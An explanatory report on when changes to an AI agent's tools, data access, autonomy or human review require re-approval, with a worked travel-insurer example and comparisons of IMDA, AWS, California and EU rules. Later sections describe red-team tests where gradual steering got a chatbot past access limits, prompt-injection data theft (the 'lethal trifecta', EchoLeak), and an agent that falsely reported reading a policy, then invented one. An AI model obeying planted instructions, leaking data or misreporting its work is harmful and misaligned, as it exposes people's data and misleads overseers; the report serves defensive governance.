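# Material changes to an AI agent's role: data access, write permissions, human review and the people affected

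## An agent's operating role and the cost of its errors

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries out those steps through tools. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, sort IT requests and draft documents. An organisation approves an agent for a particular operating role, which consists of its purpose, what it may read and do, who checks its work, how fast it works and whom its actions affect. This role can change long after the approval, for example when someone connects the agent to another database, lets it send the letters it used to draft, or stops checking its work. Such a change is material when the earlier approval no longer covers the agent. To judge whether it does, the organisation needs a way to compare the consequences of the agent's errors before and after the change.

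### Tools, permissions and the system of record

A language model on its own only produces text. It affects other things through tools, which are functions it can call to search a folder, query a database, run a program or send an email. Permissions limit what each tool can do. For example, one database connection may only let the agent look up records, while another also lets it change them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Stein points out that an agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot itself act on the mistake.

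Action tools are becoming the norm. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Over that period, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of estimated use. The estimate is based on downloads, which show what people installed but are only a rough guide to what their agents did.

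The cost of an agent's error depends a good deal on whether the action reaches a system of record, the database an organisation treats as authoritative for a kind of fact, such as an insurer's claims, an employer's salaries or a hospital's patients. A wrong figure in a draft has no effect until someone reads it, but once it is in the system of record, other staff and programs act on it as if it were correct.

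### Action-space and autonomy

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5, is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. Mondaq's legal commentary *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework* notes that it creates no binding legal duties. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

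An agent can have a large action-space and little autonomy, or the reverse. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has a tiny action-space but may run in the background all day with nobody watching, while an agent with many tools may keep stopping to ask its user what to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses these two examples to argue that organisations can control an agent's action-space, which the paper calls "agency", separately from its autonomy. IMDA's example is a software engineering agent. In its most restricted form, it can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one. In its least restricted form, it browses the web and writes, tests and releases code without asking.

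Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. Stein gives the example of Claude Code, a coding agent that a user can configure to complete many actions from a single prompt. An agent's operating role can therefore change a great deal after approval, even if its model and tools stay the same.

An agent's action-space includes what it can read. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of agents in regulated settings, argues that access to information constrains an agent as much as the scope of its actions does. What a tool makes possible can also differ from what the organisation has authorised. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, counts as part of an agent's authority the power to represent the organisation and, where the organisation explicitly grants it, the power to make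 binding commitments. Two agents with the same email tool can therefore have quite different roles if one may only acknowledge a claim and the other may accept it.

### Four degrees of human involvement

IMDA describes four arrangements between an agent and the person responsible for it:

- Agent proposes, human operates: the person reviews and approves every action.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
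- Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount.
- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The scheme draws on Feng and colleagues, who define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's version has no separate role for the consultant, whom the agent asks for direction but who cannot take over the work. The original's top level also leaves the user less control, since the observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

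The four degrees determine how often a person has the chance to stop an error, but how much protection they give depends on what the person does with each request. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent needs only a simple approval to go ahead, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

An agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sketches a hospital discharge system in which agents may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists on their own, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. IMDA reports a similar system in use at Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of IT ticket on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically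 review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

### What raises the risk

IMDA writes, "Risk is a function of likelihood and impact," but does not specify the function. It lists factors for each and warns that the lists are not exhaustive. The table below shows these factors. Its last column is an interpretation that links each factor to a term in the loss formula that follows.

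| Factor | IMDA files it under | What to look at | Term it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | How much error the domain tolerates; how many business processes rely on the agent | Mean loss |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory persists between sessions | Mean loss |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading only, or also changing; a few set tools, or many | Mean loss |
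| Reversibility | Impact | How easily the organisation can undo a change | Mean loss |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Leaks to outside systems or disruption of them; exposure to hostile instructions and attacks | Mean loss and error rate |
| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | A set procedure, or the agent's own judgement | Error rate |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Number of steps, and the analysis each one takes | Error rate |
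| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | How little the organisation can see and control | Error rate and catch rate |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents, feedback loops, handovers | Error rate |

External systems appear under both headings because they can affect both the likelihood and the severity of harm. An agent that can reach the open web may read a page on which an attacker has planted instructions, which makes a harmful action more likely. If the agent can also send data out, that action does more harm.

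The table has no row for the number of actions. IMDA treats speed and volume separately, as conditions that make the other risks worse, because an agent can act faster than any overseer can detect and stop it. But an assessment of a change of role should include volume in the calculation itself, because an agent that does the same work equally well for ten times as many customers makes ten times as many mistakes.

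### The loss formula

One simple way to fill in IMDA's open function is to calculate the loss to expect over a period such as a month:

expected loss = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × mean loss per uncaught error

The error rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those errors stopped before they take effect, so 1 − catch rate is the share that gets through. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of errors that take effect doubles from 20% to 40%.

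The last term covers very different kinds of mistake, and it helps to split it:

mean loss = (reversible share × cost of reversing) + (irreversible share × cost of an irreversible error)

IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A database change that looks easy to undo may not be if it has already triggered an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

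### A travel insurer's claims agent

The arithmetic uses an invented example, in which a travel insurer has an agent draft decisions on claims. The agent reads the claim form, the customer's attached documents and the policy wording, then proposes to pay, part-pay or refuse, with reasons. A human handler checks every draft, makes the decision and enters it in the claims database. The agent cannot write to that database, contact customers or pay anyone. IMDA calls this arrangement "agent proposes, human operates". It is the approved baseline, meaning the operating role at the last review.

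Real organisations run agents in much this way. In one of IMDA's case studies, Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to read tax submissions, annual reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Human reviewers validate and approve the memo, and the agents have no authority to make decisions.

The claims agent handles 10,000 claims a month and gets 2% of its drafts wrong, or 200 a month. The handlers catch 80% of these, so 40 errors take effect. Of those, 90% are reversible and cost $20 each, roughly the price of reopening a file. The other 10% cost $1,320 each; a typical example might be an overpayment that the insurer never recovers. The mean loss per uncaught error is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $1,320 = $150, so the expected loss is 40 × $150 = $6,000 a month.

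The 4 irreversible errors account for $5,280 of that, or 88%, and the 36 reversible ones for the other $720. The catch rate is therefore less informative than it seems, because it counts all errors alike. Suppose the handlers still let 40 errors through, so the catch rate stays at 80%. If they concentrate on the dangerous drafts and only 1 of the 40 errors is irreversible, the monthly loss drops to $2,100. If they check the easy drafts carefully and the hard ones carelessly, and 8 of the 40 are irreversible, the loss rises to $11,200.

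An insurer would also have trouble knowing its catch rate. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify what an agent proposes, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. In the example, handlers who catch 80% of errors and leave correct drafts alone change just 1.6% of what they see, while those who catch 40% change 0.8%. Both rates look low, and the insurer can't work out the catch rate from either one without knowing how many drafts were wrong to begin with. Someone has to recheck a sample independently to find out, and the sample has to be large because, at the 80% catch rate, one would expect only two uncaught errors among 500 finished decisions.

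The share of irreversible errors is just as hard to determine from published data, so an organisation has to estimate its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, both in Claude Code and over the public API that outside developers use to connect their software to Anthropic's models. According to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Those figures cover all actions, not just errors, and about half of the tool calls were in software engineering. The 10% in the example is a share of uncaught errors in insurance claims, so the 0.8% neither supports nor contradicts it.

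### Actions taken before anyone finds a fault

The formula describes unrelated mistakes that occur at a steady rate. But some faults are systematic, and a single cause affects every case of a certain kind until somebody notices. IMDA's case studies include an example from the compliance company Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires. Early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when its document store held several versions of the same document, some of them expired. To address this, the team structured the documents so that the agent would draw only on current ones.

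For faults like that a second quantity is more useful:

actions taken before a systematic fault is found = rate × time to detection

At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer's agent drafts about 333 decisions a day. If it starts working from an outdated policy wording and nobody notices for three days, it will have drafted about 1,000 decisions. The old wording may affect only some of them, but the insurer has to recheck all 1,000 to find out which. Human review may not help much, because a handler who checks the drafts against the same outdated wording will find that they match.

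The exposure from a fault depends on the agent's speed multiplied by the time taken to detect the fault. If an agent works ten times as fast, a fault has to be detected in a tenth of the time to keep the exposure the same.

### What lies outside the formula

Expected loss is an average, so a rare, very large loss barely changes it. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each month of leaking every claimant's medical documents, at a cost of $10 million. That adds $1,000 to the expected monthly loss, less than the cost of one irreversible error in the example. But a leak would cost as much as 139 years of the insurer's ordinary errors. A year without a leak is almost no evidence about whether the monthly chance is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Stein cites accidents on this scale, in which agents in live use mistakenly deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

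Errors that occur together can make one month far worse than the rest without changing the average. If the 40 uncaught errors a month were independent of one another, most months would have between about 27 and 53, and the insurer could plan for that. A common cause could produce 480 errors in one month and none in the other eleven, with the same yearly total. Many agents also run on the same few language models, so a flaw in one model can affect every agent that runs on it. Stein warns of correlated failures across financial systems for this reason, and the World Economic Forum makes the same point about the agents inside a single company. An error in one step of a process can also cause errors in later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock.

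Some harms are hard to measure in money. The $20 for a reversible error is the insurer's cost. A traveller whose claim the insurer wrongly refused may spend weeks arguing about a hospital bill, and one who gives up without complaining doesn't appear in the figures. Some of the people harmed never dealt with the agent. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* described how a Meta agent gave out the home address of a man in Canada who was selling something on Facebook Marketplace, and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without his knowledge. Any dollar figure for that harm would be close to arbitrary, and adding it to the $6,000 would make the total look more exact than it is. It is better to describe such harms in words beside the total, with the number of people exposed to them.

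## When a change counts as material

The loss formula lets an organisation compare an agent's role before and after a change, but estimating an error rate and a catch rate takes time. A company that edits its agents' instructions every week can't redo the estimates for every edit, so it needs a quicker way to tell which changes call for a new review. Regulators, companies and researchers have produced rules that yield four tests, which often disagree about the same change.

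### The list test

Under a list test, a change is material if it belongs to a type named in advance. IMDA advises organisations to define which types of change trigger a review. Its examples include technical changes, such as a model update or a modified tool, and changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a shift in its business context. It also lists degraded performance and new compliance requirements.

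IMDA then suggests grading each change by risk. A minor change, such as refining the prompt (the written instructions given to the model), may get a lighter review. A material change, such as a model update or an adjustment of autonomy, may need a full governance review. A critical change, which affects high-stakes decisions, may need a new risk assessment immediately. After a material or critical change, the earlier approval no longer covers the agent.

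The grades overlap, because the first two depend on the kind of change and the third depends on what the change affects. A small prompt refinement to an agent that helps decide who gets a loan could be both minor and critical. *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), avoids this problem by classifying each change by both technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is the part of the agent that changes: its prompt, a tool, the model or the architecture. Business impact ranges from none to anything that affects legal compliance. Together, they determine who has to approve the change and how much testing it needs.

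A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, sorts common changes into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers minor changes of prompt wording, logging settings and similar edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. Automated tests are enough.
- Tier 2 covers new tool integrations, changes to the structure of a prompt and adjusted model parameters. A colleague also has to review the change.
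- Tier 3 covers model changes, more autonomy, new categories of tool and modified guardrails, which are controls that constrain what an agent does. Several people have to approve, including the technical lead and the business owner.

AWS grades the tiers because heavy approval processes slow routine work, and staff then bypass them in emergencies.

### The effect test

Under an effect test, a change is material if it creates a new harm, makes an existing one more likely or larger, or weakens a safeguard. California uses this test in its consumer privacy regulations. Businesses covered by the regulations must assess the risks before they process personal information in any of six ways, including processing sensitive information and using automated technology for significant decisions about people. These duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the state privacy agency's announcement, *California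 Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025).

myctrl.tools' *7155(a)(3)* reproduces the definition in section 7155 of the regulations. A change is material if it creates a new negative impact, makes an impact that the business has already identified more likely or more severe, or makes the safeguards less effective. Examples include a new purpose, a change in the minimum personal information that the purpose requires, and risks that consumers raise, for instance when many of them complain. The business must update its assessment as soon as feasible, and no later than 45 calendar days after the change.

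A business can therefore make the change first and update the assessment within 45 days, unless the change begins one of the six activities for the first time. The agency's original proposal required an immediate update. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the 45 days give a business time to consult the employees who know about the change. The travel insurer's claims agent would draft about 15,000 decisions in that time, so anyone who approves agents will find California's definition of a material change more useful than its deadline.

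CPPA also dropped the part of its proposed definition that made a change material if it diminished the benefits of the processing. It wanted businesses to have to update their assessments less often. The result is a bit odd, because a business is supposed to weigh risks against benefits in the assessment. Suppose the insurer justified its agent by cutting the wait for a payout from ten days to two, and the wait later returns to ten. Claimants now bear the same risks for no benefit, but the change isn't material. The insurer may not reconsider whether the benefits justify the risks until the review that the regulations require every three years.

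The regulations also count only harms to consumers' privacy. FPF notes that these include discrimination and economic or psychological harm as well as data breaches. An overpayment that costs only the insurer doesn't qualify, so a company that borrows the test for its agents also has to count its own losses.

### The foreseen test

Under a foreseen test, a change can be material only if it was not planned for in the first assessment. The EU's AI Act uses this idea to define a "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider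 can therefore plan for changes such as regular model updates and make them without repeating that assessment.

Material changes are hard to identify in agents because agents can adapt while they run, for example by storing memories or responding to feedback. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify the boundary between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification as a compliance problem specific to agents. They report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on changes in behaviour at run time. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently satisfy the EU AI Act's essential requirements. A provider that can't trace the drift can't show that it stayed within the changes foreseen in the assessment.

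### The basis test

Under a basis test, a change is material if the evidence behind the approval no longer holds for the agent's current role. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that works this way. It tracks the evidence for each of an agent's permissions and narrows or widens them as the evidence changes.

Shajari separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test report can be sound but cover conditions in which the agent no longer operates. In Shajari's example, a company authorises a trading agent to execute trades on its own, using tests based on a certain level of market volatility and liquidity as evidence. When a severe disruption hits the market, the agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials have not changed, but the tests no longer apply. The system might respond by lowering the agent's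 position limits, requiring human approval for trades or restricting it to recommendations.

The paper also distinguishes two classes of change. A change is "authorization-relevant" if it could alter the evidence, the claims that rest on it, a policy condition or the permissions themselves. It is "authority-material" only if a re-evaluation actually alters what the agent may do. If a company installs a new model, repeats its tests and gets results that support the same permissions, the change was authorization-relevant but not authority-material. Because Shajari's "material" describes the outcome of a re-evaluation, an organisation needs the broader class to decide whether to re-evaluate.

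The evidence for this research proposal is thin. Shajari ran scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, including one in which the system had to reject an action approved under permissions that had since changed. Shajari claims only that the implementation worked in that one domain.

### Five changes to the claims agent

To see where the tests diverge, suppose the travel insurer makes or meets one of these changes:

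- **Model swap.** The insurer installs a newer language model and leaves the agent's permissions as they were.
- **Prompt edit.** Someone shortens the agent's instructions and deletes a line that told it to mark any claim involving a serious injury for a senior handler.
- **Read-only connection.** The agent can now look up customers' past claims, including their medical documents, but can't alter them.
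- **Changed environment.** A large airline collapses, and the agent receives thousands of claims of a kind that barely featured in its tests.
- **Added safeguard.** A new program blocks any draft that would pay more than the policy's limit.

The verdicts in the table are interpretations of the definitions, since none of the sources rules on these exact cases.

| Change | IMDA's list | AWS's tiers | Effect test | Foreseen test | Basis test |
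|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | Material | Tier 3 | Material if any harm becomes likelier or larger | Not material if the first assessment planned for it | Material: the tests used the old model |
| Prompt edit | Minor if it passes as a refinement, material as an adjustment of autonomy | Anything from Tier 1 to Tier 3 | Material: it weakens a safeguard | Material unless planned, if it affects compliance | Material if the evidence relied on the rule |
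| Read-only connection | A trigger, but in no named grade | Tier 2, or Tier 3 for a new category of tool | Material: a leak could now expose more | Depends on the plan and on compliance | Material for drafts that use the new data |
| Changed environment | A trigger, but in no named grade | No tier | Material if errors become likelier or costlier | Not material: the system is the same | Material: the tests covered different claims |
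| Added safeguard | In no named grade | Tier 3 | Not material | Usually not material | Not material, though it may support wider permissions |

The prompt edit is the most worrying row. It removes one line of text, so a developer could easily file it as a wording change. AWS reserves Tier 1 for edits that can't materially alter behaviour, which should exclude this one, but if nobody realises what the line did, the edit goes through on automated tests alone. The human handlers still check every draft, but if serious claims no longer reach the senior handlers, more of the uncaught errors may be irreversible. That can nearly double the expected loss even if the overall catch rate stays at 80%.

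When the airline collapses, the insurer has changed nothing, so there is no change request to sort into AWS's tiers. AWS separately recommends checking periodically, for example every quarter, that each agent still suits the business process it serves. At its normal rate, though, the claims agent drafts 30,000 decisions between quarterly checks. California's definition can cover some such events sooner, because consumer complaints can themselves count as a material change.

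The added safeguard falls into AWS's strictest tier because the tier covers all modified guardrails, whether the change tightens or loosens them. This approach has some merit, because the safeguard might block valid claims, and handlers who trust it might check the drafts less carefully. A manager might also cite it as a reason to give the agent more freedom, which would be a further change needing its own review.

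### Why the guidance disagrees about model swaps

IMDA gives model updates as an example of a material change, and AWS puts them in Tier 3. However, NHI Management Group, which publishes security guidance on the credentials and permissions of software such as AI agents, advises that an organisation may not have to recertify an agent in full after replacing only its model, provided the agent keeps the same permissions and handles the same data. It says that adding a tool that can send messages, change records or set off transactions usually requires recertification. This industry guidance is undated and cites no evidence for the distinction. It also lists changed behaviour after a model update as a reason to reassess an agent.

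The disagreement arises because an approval covers both what the agent can reach and how well it does its job. A security reviewer mainly wants to know the worst that could happen if the agent went wrong or an attacker took it over. That depends largely on the agent's permissions, which a model swap doesn't change. But the model affects the error rate in the loss formula, and permissions don't limit that rate. If the new model gets 4% of drafts wrong instead of 2%, the insurer's expected loss doubles to $12,000 a month. The catch rate may fall as well, because the handlers have learned to look for the old model's mistakes. If it also drops from 80% to 60%, the loss reaches $24,000.

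A model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still do more harm to some people. Suppose the old model's 200 wrong drafts a month consisted of 150 overpayments and 50 wrongful refusals, and the new model produces 100 overpayments and 80 wrongful refusals. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, but a claimant is 60% more likely to get a wrongful refusal at the drafting stage. Read literally, California's definition would make this change material if it covers harms such as these refusals, because it has no provision for offsetting a worse impact with an improvement in another. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that a change of technology might be material in itself, though the regulation's examples don't include one.

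The insurer can sensibly keep the part of the claims agent's approval that covers permissions, such as which documents it may read, but it has to repeat the tests to measure the new model's errors. Separating permissions from test results works less well for an agent with very general tools. IMDA points out that an agent with access to a computer and browser can take any action that a person could take with them. With the same permissions, a more capable model may be able to do things that the old one couldn't.

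### Weighing the objections

Lists miss cases because whoever writes them has to think of each kind of change beforehand, and the prompt edit shows how a dangerous change can resemble a harmless one. The insurer could add an entry for any edit that removes a restriction, but it would discover the next gap only after the list had missed another change. Still, a developer can apply a list in a minute, which is a great advantage. Making the list too broad also does fairly little harm, since an unnecessary review of the payment-limit program takes a few hours of staff time, while a missed change can cost thousands of dollars a month.

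The effect test requires a forecast, which may come from the team that wants the change. Small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new model gets 3% of drafts wrong instead of 2%, which would cost an extra $3,000 a month. It would need to check about 3,800 drafts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. However, many changes don't need a measurement. Deleting the escalation rule weakens a safeguard, and connecting the agent to medical documents makes a leak more serious. The test works best on changes like these and worst on model swaps, where even the direction of the effect may be unclear.

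The foreseen test can miss dangerous changes. An approval with the wording "the agent may gain further data sources" technically covers a connection to every medical record the insurer holds, even though nobody has assessed that connection. A provider that wants to avoid repeat assessments also has a reason to write its plans as broadly as possible. The test therefore depends on the quality of the plan, which should state a limit and how to check it. For example, the insurer could approve future model swaps in advance on condition that the new model makes no more errors of any serious kind than the old one on a fixed set of several thousand past claims.

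The basis test handles the airline's collapse better than the others, but it only works if the organisation wrote down what its approval relied on. If the record has only a signature and a date, a later reviewer has nothing to compare the change with. Shajari's system has the same limitation, because it follows dependencies that someone has declared to find which evidence a change affects. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed a normal mix of claims, the system won't connect the airline's collapse to them, so it shares the main weakness of lists.

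According to FPF, California's rules require a business to keep a report that includes the purpose of the processing, the categories of personal information, the approximate number of consumers and the planned safeguards. For automated decisions, the report also includes the logic of the technology, with its assumptions and limitations. The business must identify the negative impacts too, but it doesn't have to include them in the report. Someone who asks a year later whether an impact has become more likely may find no record of how likely it was at the start.

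Because the tests have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. The insurer could use a deliberately broad list to pick out changes for a closer look, then ask whether a harm has grown, a safeguard has weakened or the old evidence no longer applies. Any one of these would make the change material. A plan made in advance would exempt a change only if the change met the plan's conditions. Under this approach, the payment-limit program needs only a quick check, and the new model has to pass the error tests before it goes live. The prompt edit and the connection to past claims both have to wait for a review. The insurer can't approve or delay the airline's collapse, so it would have to monitor the mix of incoming claims and be ready to restrict the agent when that mix shifts.

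## Access to sensitive data and systems of record

An agent's role changes when it gains the ability to read personal data, confidential business data or a system of record, even if it keeps the same job and model and gains no new ability to alter anything. The tests for materiality gave conflicting results for this kind of change. Knowing that the access is "read-only" isn't enough to decide whether it is material, because two read-only connections to the same database can expose very different amounts of data to very different people.

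### How the connection works

An organisation can give an agent a copy of some records or a live connection to the database that holds them. A copy has fixed contents, so a reviewer can see what the agent might disclose, but it goes out of date. If a hospital corrects a patient's record in May, an agent with an April copy still uses the incorrect version. A live connection stays current, but it also gives the agent access to data added later. If someone adds a field for psychiatric diagnoses next year, the agent can read it the same day, even though nobody has requested a change to the agent.

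Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. Its first agent for outsiders works from a special dataset, but the internal agents choose what goes into it, and agents are often poor at telling sensitive information from harmless information.

It also matters whose access rights the agent uses. Suppose a company's internal assistant uses a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and this account can open every file. If a junior employee asks the assistant which teams face redundancies, the database returns the answer because the account has full permission, even though the employee could not have opened the file. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026),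 in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain that it arises with agents because the person who asks, the software that holds the login and the model that picks the action may all be separate. If the agent instead uses the employee's own rights, the database refuses the request. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

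Giving an agent its user's access rights also has limits. Many employees can open far more files than they would ever look for, and an agent can search all of them in seconds. An agent that works overnight may have no user whose rights it could use. IMDA adds that current login systems poorly handle agents that act for several people with different permissions.

A narrow permission that expires can work better for such jobs. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, has an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists which employees' records the agent may use. The salaries and bank details stay inside a secure hardware environment. The agent receives only reference codes and the reasons for any problems, so it has none of that data to leak.

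Some agents also have persistent memory, which lets them keep what they read after a task ends. Such an agent can bring a diagnosis from one task into a later session, perhaps while it works on someone else's case. IMDA warns that when several agents share a memory, sensitive data is more likely to end up in logs or with a less secure agent. Disconnecting the database doesn't erase what an agent has saved, so an organisation that withdraws an agent's access also has to find and delete that data.

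### How reading alone causes harm

The most obvious harm is that the agent shows data to someone with no right to see it. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal chatbot that answers questions about its business, and each user may see only certain kinds of data. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether the chatbot kept to those limits. According to IMDA, Knovel used seven user accounts and four data domains. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden data. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

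The chatbot generally blocked direct requests for restricted information, and it refused an indirect request made in a fresh conversation. But it complied when the testers made the same indirect request after several legitimate questions. It also sometimes confirmed or corrected restricted information. When Knovel repeated the tests after City Developments fixed the fault, the bypass no longer worked, but the chatbot had also begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers. Knovel scored the tests as pass or fail, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would have come across restricted data.

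The design required a check of the user's role before the chatbot retrieved anything. But an agent performed that check, which is probably why the conversation could affect it. A database that itself enforces each user's access rights would refuse an unauthorized request however the user phrased it.

An agent can also send the right recipient too much data. From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months testing agents that operate a web browser much as a person does, according to *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. In one trial, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the application didn't require, to see whether it would leave them out. The agent entered some of them anyway in "a significant number of cases" and only occasionally asked a person to confirm first,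 according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*.

IMDA, which took part in the trial, gives no percentage but reports that, in its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the extra details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it had. Fintech News Singapore also notes that these agents work from screenshots, which can capture any identification number or bank balance on the screen.

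Singapore's and Korea's AI safety institutes measured such failures more systematically. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), they gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own version of the tests and ran every task ten times with each agent. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute.

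The agents sometimes completed a task correctly without handling its data safely. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asks for the supplier's details and prices, which the agent must not share. In Singapore's version, two of the agents met every criterion for correctness in all 20 of their runs, but none of those runs met every criterion for safety. The third agent was fully safe in all 60 of its runs on the six tasks that Singapore designed, but in only 33 of 55 completed runs on the six that Korea designed. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent that protects data in one job will protect it in another.

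Most of these agents could send emails or post messages, so the tests measured reading and sending together. A language model graded the agents, and such graders make mistakes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, with a different set of agents, human checkers disagreed with 18% of the safety scores they reviewed. A common mistake was counting access alone to sensitive information as a leak. One agent's behavior in that round is also a good reason not to rely on written rules alone. After an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy, the agent reported that it had read the policy, invented a new one and followed that.

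Records that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive together. A customer's prescription, a cancelled skiing lesson and a question about flying in August may suggest that she is pregnant, even if none mentions it. An employee could draw the same conclusion but would rarely have a reason to open all three files. An agent that searches several databases may combine them routinely. Rules that grant access one file or database at a time don't prevent this. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and named "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unsolved problems. These are, roughly, limits on what a series of individually permitted actions can add up to.

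An error in a system of record can also mislead an agent. Suppose a clinic files a letter about one patient's heart disease under another patient with the same name. An agent that reads the second patient's file can reason correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about that patient. A person who checks that conclusion against the file will find that the two agree.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

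These harms need no attacker, but access to data also gives an attacker something to steal. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in content that a model reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
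- exposure to content that an attacker could control, such as web pages or incoming email
- a way to communicate with the outside.

The attack works because a model receives its user's instructions and the content of an email as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell which instructions to obey. An instruction planted in the email can make the agent look up private data and send it out. The theft fails if the agent can't access private data, doesn't read anything an attacker could have written, or can't send data out.

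A single connection can provide more than one of these capabilities. An email inbox contains both private data and text from anyone who knows the address. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a messaging tool. Willison points out that an agent only needs to be able to load an image from a website or show its user a link to click. He also describes an official connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that combined all three capabilities. It let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

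Willison lists 14 earlier products with this kind of weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. He adds three from the weeks before he wrote, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In the Copilot case, known as EchoLeak, researchers showed that an email from an outsider could make the assistant disclose a company's internal data. Later in 2025, Willison added a similar demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Reports like these show that the attack works on real products, but not how often criminals use it.

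The vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on Willison's 2025 list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can't protect a customer who recreates the combination by connecting tools from different sources. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 50 differently worded documents has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

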